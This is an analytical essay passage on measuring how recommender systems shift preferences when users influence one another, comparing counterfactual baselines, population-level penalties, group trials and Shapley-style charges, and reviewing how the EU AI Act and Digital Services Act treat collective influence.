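*Causal Diagrams for Interference* distinguishes three ways one person's treatment can affect another person. In direct interference, Ben's treatment affects Ana's outcome without first changing Ben's outcome. In allocational interference, the treatment sorts people into groups whose members then affect each other. In contagion, Ben's treatment changes Ben's outcome, which then changes Ana's. If the outcome is how much a person likes techno, an effect on Ana that passes through Ben's tastes is contagion.

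A network can contain many such paths. *Network Structural Equation Models for Causal Mediation and Spillover Effects* (Kundu and Song, 2024) considers a treatment that works partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Standard mediation methods assume no interference, which leaves two paths from a person's treatment to that person's outcome: one direct and one through the mediator. Kundu and Song's network model has seven. These are the paths when the treatment is a set of recommendations, the mediator is a person's tastes, and the outcome is Ana's clicks:

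| Path to Ana's clicks | Cut if Ana's tastes are handled alone? | Cut if everyone's tastes are handled together? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's recommendations, directly | No | No |
| Ana's recommendations, through Ana's tastes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's recommendations, through Ben's tastes | No | Yes |
| Ben's recommendations, directly | No | No |
| Ben's recommendations, through Ana's tastes | No | Yes |
| Ben's recommendations, through Ben's tastes | No | Yes |
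| Recommendations to a friend of Ben's, through Ben's tastes | No | Yes |

Five of the seven paths run through somebody's tastes, and the user-by-user method cuts only one of them. The other two paths are direct and can stay. For example, Ben might get a link to a song and forward it to Ana without either of them changing what they like. Kundu and Song's equations have no arrow from one person's mediator to another's, so a chain in which Ben's tastes change Ana's and Ana's change someone else's would add paths beyond these seven.

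A designer needs data over time to estimate how strong these paths are. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that observations from a single moment can't identify contagion as a causal process. If Ana and Ben both like techno today, either could have influenced the other.

### One delicate state for everyone

The designer can close the paths through tastes by treating the tastes of all users as one delicate state. The score for Ana's clicks then uses as its baseline the tastes she would have had if everyone had received default recommendations. Changing Ben's tastes no longer affects that score, and the baseline no longer depends on anything the recommender has done to Ben. In the two-person example, Ana's baseline stays at 2 no matter what Ben hears.

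Farquhar and colleagues' news simulation already had a joint delicate state, although its user types didn't influence each other directly. The same definition would work in a population where people do influence each other, if the designer could simulate how tastes spread.

A joint delicate state removes the incentive to change tastes, but tastes may still change. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise the user could still show that content because it suits the user's present views, and the user would become more radical. The ordinary drift in their simulation is another example.

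Social influence can enlarge these side effects too. In the linear example, an accidental push of d to everyone still becomes a shift of 5d. Farquhar and colleagues require stability, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to do harm, before they consider their method safe. Testing people in isolation could make a population look much more stable than it is. Pushing one user in the linear example produces a shift of about d, and pushing one person in the wedding example usually produces no shift. Testing stability would require pushing many connected people at once.

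### The case for comparing one user at a time

None of these failures matters much if users barely influence each other. With g at 0.1, the penalty captures 90% of the total shift, and the missing 10% is probably smaller than the error in estimating anyone's tastes. The large group effects on Kuaishou and in the Facebook voting experiment concern sharing and voting, so we can't infer g for tastes from them. The value of 0.8 may be far too high for most tastes.

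Influence can also be negative. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) notes that spillovers can reduce a treatment's overall effect as well as increase it. If g is −0.5, a per-user penalty counts 150% of the shift, so it errs on the side of caution.

In an extreme case, the whole penalty could be a false alarm. In *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) describes the reverse of the two-shooters puzzle: each act makes someone worse off, but the acts together make nobody worse off. A recommender could have similar effects. Suppose people enjoy new music less when they know less of it than their friends. If only Ana loses the recommender, she falls behind and loses interest, but if everyone loses it, nobody falls behind and nobody's interest changes. A penalty computed user by user would count a shift in every user, although the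 system has shifted none of them.

A penalty computed user by user can still be too small when the spillover effect is negative. If a system's individual effect on a taste is 1 and its spillover effect is −4, the total effect is −3. The penalty counts only the individual effect, which is a third the size of the total and in the opposite direction.

The one-user-off baseline may also be the right one when a system wrongs a particular person. Suppose a recommender keeps showing betting content to someone who is trying to stop gambling. To find out what it did to that person, we would ask what they would have wanted without those recommendations, but with the same friends and in the same society. That is a different question from how popular betting would be if nobody had a recommender.

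The one-user-off baseline can make such targeting easier to see. Suppose the recommender in the linear example pushes Ana by 2d and everyone else by d. Against the one-user-off baseline, Ana shifts by about 2d and everyone else by about d, so Ana stands out. Against the all-off baseline, the shifts are about 6d and 5d, and a check for unusual treatment could easily miss the difference. A company could reasonably use both baselines.

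Another defence is that there is nothing wrong with getting tastes from other people. Carroll and colleagues note that people routinely change their preferences "naturally", and friends are one of the main reasons. If Ben loves techno and shares it with Ana, penalising the recommender for Ana's new taste may seem to treat friendship as manipulation. A penalty for every taste that spreads might even encourage a platform to hide songs that friends would enjoy sharing.

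The all-off baseline removes only the influence that starts with the system, not friends' influence on each other, which is why it is 2 and not 0.4 in the linear example. If Ben would have found techno without the recommender, he also plays it in the car in the baseline, and the recommender isn't penalized for it. People can still disagree about responsibility, since Ben chose to play the music and Ana chose to listen. That might justify a lower penalty for influence that passes through willing friends, but not a penalty of zero in every case.

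### Wrongs to one person and power over many

Some political philosophers think it is too narrow to judge automated influence only by whether it wrongs individuals. They also consider the social structure it creates, including who gains power over whom. For example, targeted political messages may have little chance of changing any one person's vote, in which case no recipient has a strong complaint. But a company that can shift the vote across a whole population by a percentage point might decide an election. These philosophers object to so few people having this power, whichever side wins.

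Part of this objection applies only to per-user penalties that ignore small shifts. Suppose a system shifts 10 million people by 0.01 points each, and they don't influence each other. A penalty that adds up every shift comes to 100,000 points, while one that ignores shifts below 0.1 comes to zero. The designer can fix this by including the small shifts in the sum, without changing the baseline. The sum itself is wrong only when people influence each other.

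The objection about power would remain even if the measurement were perfect. Whoever runs the penalty decides which world counts as the baseline, which changes are acceptable and how much engagement to give up to prevent the unacceptable ones. The philosophers argue that societies should make such decisions collectively, because no individual has a right to a particular outcome for everyone. They also warn that fixing the harms of large platforms often gives those platforms more power. An all-off baseline could have the same effect, because estimating it requires knowing who influences whom, and a company could use that knowledge to steer a population through its most influential members.

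## Can the baseline be set for the whole population instead?

If user-by-user baselines miss the effects people have on one another, the baseline has to cover many people together. A designer could simulate a world where nobody has the system, penalise changes in the population's overall distribution of preferences, withdraw the system from whole groups, or penalise each action for its effect on every user. Each option requires different information, and each can be tried on the invented populations used so far.

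### Simulating everyone without the system

The most direct replacement is the all-off baseline, for which the designer simulates how all users' tastes would develop together if the recommender were withdrawn from everyone. In the example of 1,000 users, Ana's baseline becomes 2 instead of 6, and the penalty captures all 5 points of the shift. It also captures the wedding norm, which the designer could not detect by withdrawing the recommender from a single user. Because the simulation gives each person a separate baseline, the designer can see who has changed as well as how much the average has moved.

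The hard part is getting the information the simulation needs, which includes who influences whom, how strongly, and how tastes would have developed anyway. For instance, to run Tsirtsis and colleagues' model without its AI editor, a researcher needs to know the whole network and every person's stubbornness and innate opinion.

A platform may be unable to recover these from its own records if the records all date from after the system reached everyone. In the linear example, everyone's liking for techno is now 7, and the recommender's direct push is 1. Very different histories fit these facts:

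| Strength of social influence, g | User's own component, b | Liking today | All-off baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7 | 2 |

The designer can't tell these rows apart by experimenting on isolated users, and needs an experiment on groups or records from before the launch. When influence is strong, even a good estimate of g leaves the all-off baseline very uncertain. If g is between 0.75 and 0.85, the baseline could be anywhere from 3 down to 0.3.

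### Penalising change in the population's distribution

A designer who can't reconstruct each person's baseline could set one for the whole population. The penalty would compare the actual distribution of preferences with the distribution that would have existed without the system. An anonymous survey can measure the first, and a comparison population might be used to estimate the second. The podcast study similarly estimated how common the word "delve" would have been without ChatGPT.

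This penalty would apply to the shared taste for techno and the wedding norm, because both change the distribution. But a distribution records how many people hold each opinion, not which people hold it. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows that the distribution can stay nearly the same while individuals' opinions change a great deal.

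In their model, each user's next opinion is a weighted average of the user's initial opinion x_0, current opinion x_k and latest recommendation u_k:

x_(k+1) = a x_0 + b x_k + (1 − a − b) u_k.

The recommender can't see opinions, only engagement, which is higher when a recommendation is closer to the user's opinion. It repeats whichever past recommendation got the most engagement, apart from occasional random trials. In the simplest case, it makes one random trial per user at the start and repeats that recommendation forever. Setting x_(k+1) equal to x_k then gives the user's final opinion:

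x = c x_0 + (1 − c) u_0, where c = a / (1 − b).

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, then c is one third, and each user ends up two thirds of the way from their initial opinion to a randomly chosen recommendation. Suppose the initial opinions and the recommendations follow the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), with mean 0 and variance σ².

To measure how far the population has moved, line everyone up from lowest to highest opinion before and after, compare the people at each position, and average the squared differences. (This is the squared type-2 Wasserstein distance.) The final opinions still follow a bell curve with mean 0, but mixing two independent quantities narrows it. Its standard deviation is σ√(1/9 + 4/9), or about 0.745σ, so the squared distance is

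(1 − 0.745)² σ² ≈ 0.065σ².

To measure how far individuals have moved, compare each person's final opinion with their own initial one. The shift is two thirds of the gap between u_0 and x_0, and the average squared gap between two independent draws is 2σ². The average squared shift is therefore

(4/9) × 2σ² ≈ 0.89σ².

The individual figure is almost 14 times the population figure. About 35% of users end up on the other side of the average from where they started, but a pollster would see only a slight narrowing of opinion. If *a* shrinks towards zero, so that initial opinions stop mattering, the distribution of opinion across the population doesn't change. Each user takes on an opinion drawn at random from the same bell curve, so the average squared shift is 2σ².

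The result depends on the recommendations having the same distribution as the initial opinions. Lanzetti and colleagues simulated 5,000 users whose opinions started between 0 and 2, with recommendations centred on 0 and a new random trial every fifth step. The population moved towards the recommendations, and most users' opinions fell. In a wider set of simulations, individuals tended to change most in the populations that changed least, but only when users gave little weight to their initial opinions.

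These users don't interact, so social influence doesn't cause the mismatch between the two levels. Lanzetti and colleagues say their model could be extended to include such influence, though they think users mainly influence each other through the recommender. A similar mismatch can occur when people do interact. In some of Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulations, individual opinions kept changing after the average had settled.

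A penalty on the distribution alone could even encourage steering. Suppose a recommender gains engagement by moving 1,000 people's liking for techno from 3 to 7. It can cancel the penalty by moving another 1,000 people from 7 to 3, so the penalty gives it an incentive to steer twice as many people.

Individual shifts can't replace the population measure either. If half of a town likes techno at 4 and the other half at 5, and everyone's liking rises by 1, the average individual shift is 1 and the town as a whole has moved by 1. If the two halves swap tastes instead, the average individual shift is still 1, but the town has the same mix of tastes as before. A very small average shift from the all-off baseline can rule out a large change in the population, but a large average doesn't show whether the population has moved. A designer who cares about both levels has to measure both, for example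 with surveys that follow the same people over time.

### Withdrawing the system from groups

A designer could compute the baseline by withdrawing the recommender from one group at a time, such as a school, a town or a circle of friends. This is less ambitious than simulating a world without the recommender. The designer could also run this as an experiment, leaving some groups without the recommender and watching how their tastes develop, which requires fewer assumptions about how tastes spread.

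What the designer does need to know is which people mainly influence each other. In the linear example with g = 0.8, suppose that there are many groups and that a share q of the influence on each person comes from inside their own group. Withdrawing the recommender from one group then lowers its members' liking for techno by about

d / (1 − 0.8q).

| Influence from inside the group, q | Fall when the group loses the system | Share of the total effect |
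|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00d | 20% |
| 45% | 1.56d | 31% |
| 90% | 3.57d | 71% |
| 99% | 4.81d | 96% |
| 100% | 5.00d | 100% |

Even a small leak matters because influence passes between people repeatedly, and some of it leaves the group each time. When 90% of influence stays inside the group, the group baseline still misses 29% of the shift. At 45%, roughly the share of Kuaishou's videos that people sent within their own clusters, the group baseline isn't much better than the one-user-off baseline.

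Groups also have to be big enough to include the people who produce the effect together. If the 100 people in the wedding example attend each other's weddings, withdrawing the recommender from ten of them leaves 90 who still use it, and the norm persists. If each group of ten had its own weddings and its own norm, withdrawing the recommender from one group could show the whole effect.

A real trial also can't by itself supply the personal baseline that a path-specific objective uses to score Ana's clicks, because a town without the recommender has no counterpart to Ana. The trial does show what similar towns would prefer without the recommender, so it can provide a baseline distribution for the population penalty or an estimate of g for a simulation.

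### Charging each action for its effect on all users

Parfit's later view suggests assessing each action separately but counting its effects on everyone. Raising Ana's liking for techno by d would then incur a penalty for the full 5d. A pollution tax similarly makes a factory pay for the harm its smoke does to the whole town, not just to its own workers.

The designer has to know how far each action's effects spread, which may vary enormously between people. Suppose one of the 1,000 users is a DJ. Everyone else gives half of their attention to the DJ's taste and half to the average of the others, while all of them influence the DJ equally. With g still at 0.8, pushing the DJ's liking by d raises it by about 2.1d and raises each of the other 999 people's liking by about 1.4d, for a total of roughly 1,430d across all users. Pushing anyone else's liking by d produces a total of about 3.6d.

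If the penalty counted only changes in the person receiving the recommendation, it would be about 2.1d for the DJ and 1d for anyone else, so the system could steer the population through the DJ with little penalty. The full penalty for pushing the DJ is about 400 times as large as for pushing another user. The full penalties for pushing all 1,000 people add up to 5,000d, the same total as with the all-off baseline.

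That agreement depends on effects adding up. They don't for the wedding norm, which needs 50 people, and every charge is zero when the recommender serves all 100. The Shapley value, from game theory, restores the right total. To calculate it, imagine that the recommender starts serving the 100 people one by one, in random order. Whoever comes 50th triggers the norm and incurs a charge for all 100 changes. Each person has a 1 in 100 chance of coming 50th, so the average charge, which is the Shapley value, is 1 per person, and the charges add up to 100. However, this method divides up a collective effect and no longer measures what any one action changed.

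The table compares the four replacements, assuming in each case that the designer has the right information.

| Replacement | What the designer has to know | Shared taste for techno | Wedding norm | People swapping tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate everyone without the system | Who influences whom, and how tastes develop anyway | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Penalise change in the distribution | The population's preferences with and without the system | Caught | Caught | Missed |
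| Withdraw from groups | Which people mainly influence each other | Mostly caught if few influences cross between groups | Caught only if the groups are big enough | Caught if researchers follow the same people over time |
| Charge each action | How far each action's effects spread | Caught | Caught only with averaging over orders | Caught |

Simulating everyone does best in the table and requires the most knowledge. A platform could start with group trials, which need the least theory, and use them to test a simulation. But all four approaches assume there is a definite answer to what people would have wanted without the system.

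### More than one world without the system

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. Changing one person's threshold by 1 therefore reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

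In the second crowd, a riot of 100 would also sustain itself, because each person would see 99 others taking part. Replace rioting with going to techno nights, and suppose a recommender briefly persuades one of the two people with threshold 2 to go. Two people are now going, so the other person with threshold 2 joins, and everyone else follows one by one. If the recommender shuts down a month later, all 100 keep going. A designer who simulated that shutdown would conclude that the recommender had changed nothing. Simulating a world in which the recommender never launched would instead give a baseline of one person.

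Brock and Durlauf (2001) studied a smoother version in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*. People choose between two options according to their private preferences, chance and a wish to conform. Let m be the average choice, from −1 if everyone picks the first option to 1 if everyone picks the second. The outcomes that can sustain themselves satisfy

m = tanh(βh + βJm),

where h is the average private preference for the second option, J is the strength of conformity, and β is larger when chance matters less. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. If nobody has a private preference, so that h = 0, and βJ is 1.5, there are three solutions. About 7%, 50% or 93% of people pick the second option. The 50% outcome is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the population to one of the others.

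So a no-agent baseline for this population could be 7% or 93%. Averaging the two gives 50%, which is the one outcome that wouldn't last. If we chose whichever was closer to the current figure, a recommender that had tipped the population from 7% to 93% would be judged to have had no effect. Starting the simulation from records made before the launch helps, but chance still affects the outcome, as it did in Music Lab's eight worlds.

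The designer can instead give each outcome a probability. If the population would have reached 93% half the time and 7% the other half, and the recommender made the higher share certain, it raised the expected share by 43 percentage points. This is a sensible measure, but it requires estimating how likely each outcome was, and the designer can observe only one history. This problem doesn't appear in the linear example or the standard model behind Tsirtsis and colleagues' work, because each has a single long-run outcome without the AI.

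### A random recommender is also a treatment

At population scale, Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shifts would mean giving random recommendations to everyone, and Lanzetti and colleagues' model shows what this might do. If each user gets a new random recommendation at every step, the population's average opinion eventually settles at

c × (initial average) + (1 − c) × (average of the recommendations).

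With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7 again, the initial average counts for one third and the catalogue for two thirds. If people's average liking for techno starts at 2 and the catalogue would suit a liking of 5, the average rises to 4. A designer using this baseline would classify that 2-point rise as natural.

Random recommendations can also make people more alike. Suppose the catalogue has the same average and spread as people's initial opinions. The population's average then stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to about 44% of its original value, because everyone hears a long random sample from the same catalogue. A real recommender that preserved the original spread of opinions would appear to have driven people apart when compared with this baseline.

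These numbers come from a model without social influence, and real people may be less responsive. An all-off baseline would avoid the problem by removing the app as well, but the designer would then have to decide what people would do instead.

### Other systems would fill the gap

If one music recommender closed, its users would probably find another. Suppose two companies each serve half of a population with nearly identical recommenders, and each company's users would switch to the other if theirs closed. Closing one recommender would change almost nobody's taste. Each company could truthfully report that its own all-off effect was close to zero, even though closing both would lower everyone's liking for techno by 5d.

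This is Parfit's case of the two shooters, with companies in place of the gunmen. Here the companies are separate decision-makers, so neither can be treated as having made the whole decision. If a regulator averaged over the orders in the same way, the first company to close in each order would change nothing and the second would account for the full 5d, so each company would be responsible for half of it.

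Which baseline is right depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to launch might reasonably take its rivals as given. A government that wants to know how recommenders as a whole have changed musical taste would need a baseline without any of them. Even in that baseline, radio stations, adverts and charts would influence people's taste. There is no version of Ana free from influence, so somebody has to decide which influences count as background.

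### Changes that people would welcome

Suppose a recommender helps a norm against drink-driving spread through a town where it wouldn't otherwise have caught on. The all-off baseline would count the entire change as a departure. If the norm spread from person to person, the penalty would be several times larger than for a change in a private habit. A penalty against the one-user-off baseline might have allowed the new norm, because it misses most changes in norms. Switching to the all-off baseline therefore makes the penalty better at stopping good changes as well as harmful ones.

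Carroll has conceded that a system that follows natural preference shifts might fail to bring about beneficial and legitimate changes, because those changes wouldn't have happened without the AI. But Carroll thinks the baseline at least guarantees that the system's effect isn't arbitrarily bad, which is an advantage when nobody can reliably tell good influence from bad. How much that guarantee is worth depends on how good the baseline is. If a town would have remained prejudiced without the recommender, a penalty on every collective change also discourages the system from reducing that prejudice.

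One response is to use the population baseline to measure shifts without automatically penalizing them. A large shift would prompt an investigation, and people could then discuss whether they wanted the shift. This is close to how Carroll and colleagues described their original check. However, someone would need the authority to decide, and a town's residents may disagree about its norms.

Another response is to remove the recommender's incentive to change tastes without penalizing the change itself. Under a path-specific objective that treats everyone's tastes as one delicate state, the recommender would have no reason to promote the drink-driving norm, but the norm could still spread as a side effect because people found the videos persuasive. Harmful norms could spread in the same way. No choice of baseline avoids this trade-off, because a baseline only describes what would have happened,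 whether or not that would have been better.

### What EU law requires

European Union law already covers some effects on groups and on society. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, and its Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons".

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists several conditions that must all hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. People must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or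 economic, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" sets a legal no-agent baseline. For a group, the natural reading is that the technique is removed for everyone at once, which would be closer to withdrawing a system from the whole group than from one user. But the Act doesn't specify this. *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments* (2024) criticised the draft for not defining "group" and for leaving unclear how a group could seek redress.

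Most of the collective influence discussed so far would probably fall outside the ban anyway. A recommender that spreads techno by showing people tracks they enjoy isn't obviously using a manipulative technique, however far the taste spreads. The ban also requires significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. But a system could influence ten million people slightly without seriously harming any one of them, and it isn't clear that a court would add up the effects.

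The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is better suited to small effects on many people. Article 34 requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must also do so before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and information, and on civic discourse and elections. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* notes that platforms must consider the design of their recommender systems, but that the law defines the types and sources of risk only vaguely.

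Article 34 doesn't mention preference shifts or specify a baseline for comparison. A platform could assess a new feed using a small trial of individual users and find almost no effect on civic discourse, even if a full launch would have a large one. The duty to assess features before launch makes this more likely, because a small trial may be the only evidence available by then.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together leave a "severe accountability gap" for AI tools that slant what people write and read. Under the AI Act, a system intended to influence voting counts as high-risk, but a tool that polishes posts isn't intended to do that. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess systemic risks, but a slight slant in edited text probably wouldn't qualify. The duty to label AI-generated text applies mainly to text that informs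 the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text under human editorial control. The researchers think biased editing could harm civic discourse, but they doubt that courts would treat it as a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act without evidence of a causal link.

Their analysis doesn't discuss Article 5, and it describes the AI Act as not yet in force, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. Neither point undermines the argument about the other provisions, which rests on what those provisions cover. The gap in the Digital Services Act seems easier to close, since its wording already extends to effects on society. Regulators lack a way to show that a platform caused such an effect, which would require evidence from whole groups.

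The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5 of the AI Act in July 2026. The reason given in its recitals is the spread of AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not the manipulation of groups. Under the AI Act's recitals, the European Commission should consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change.
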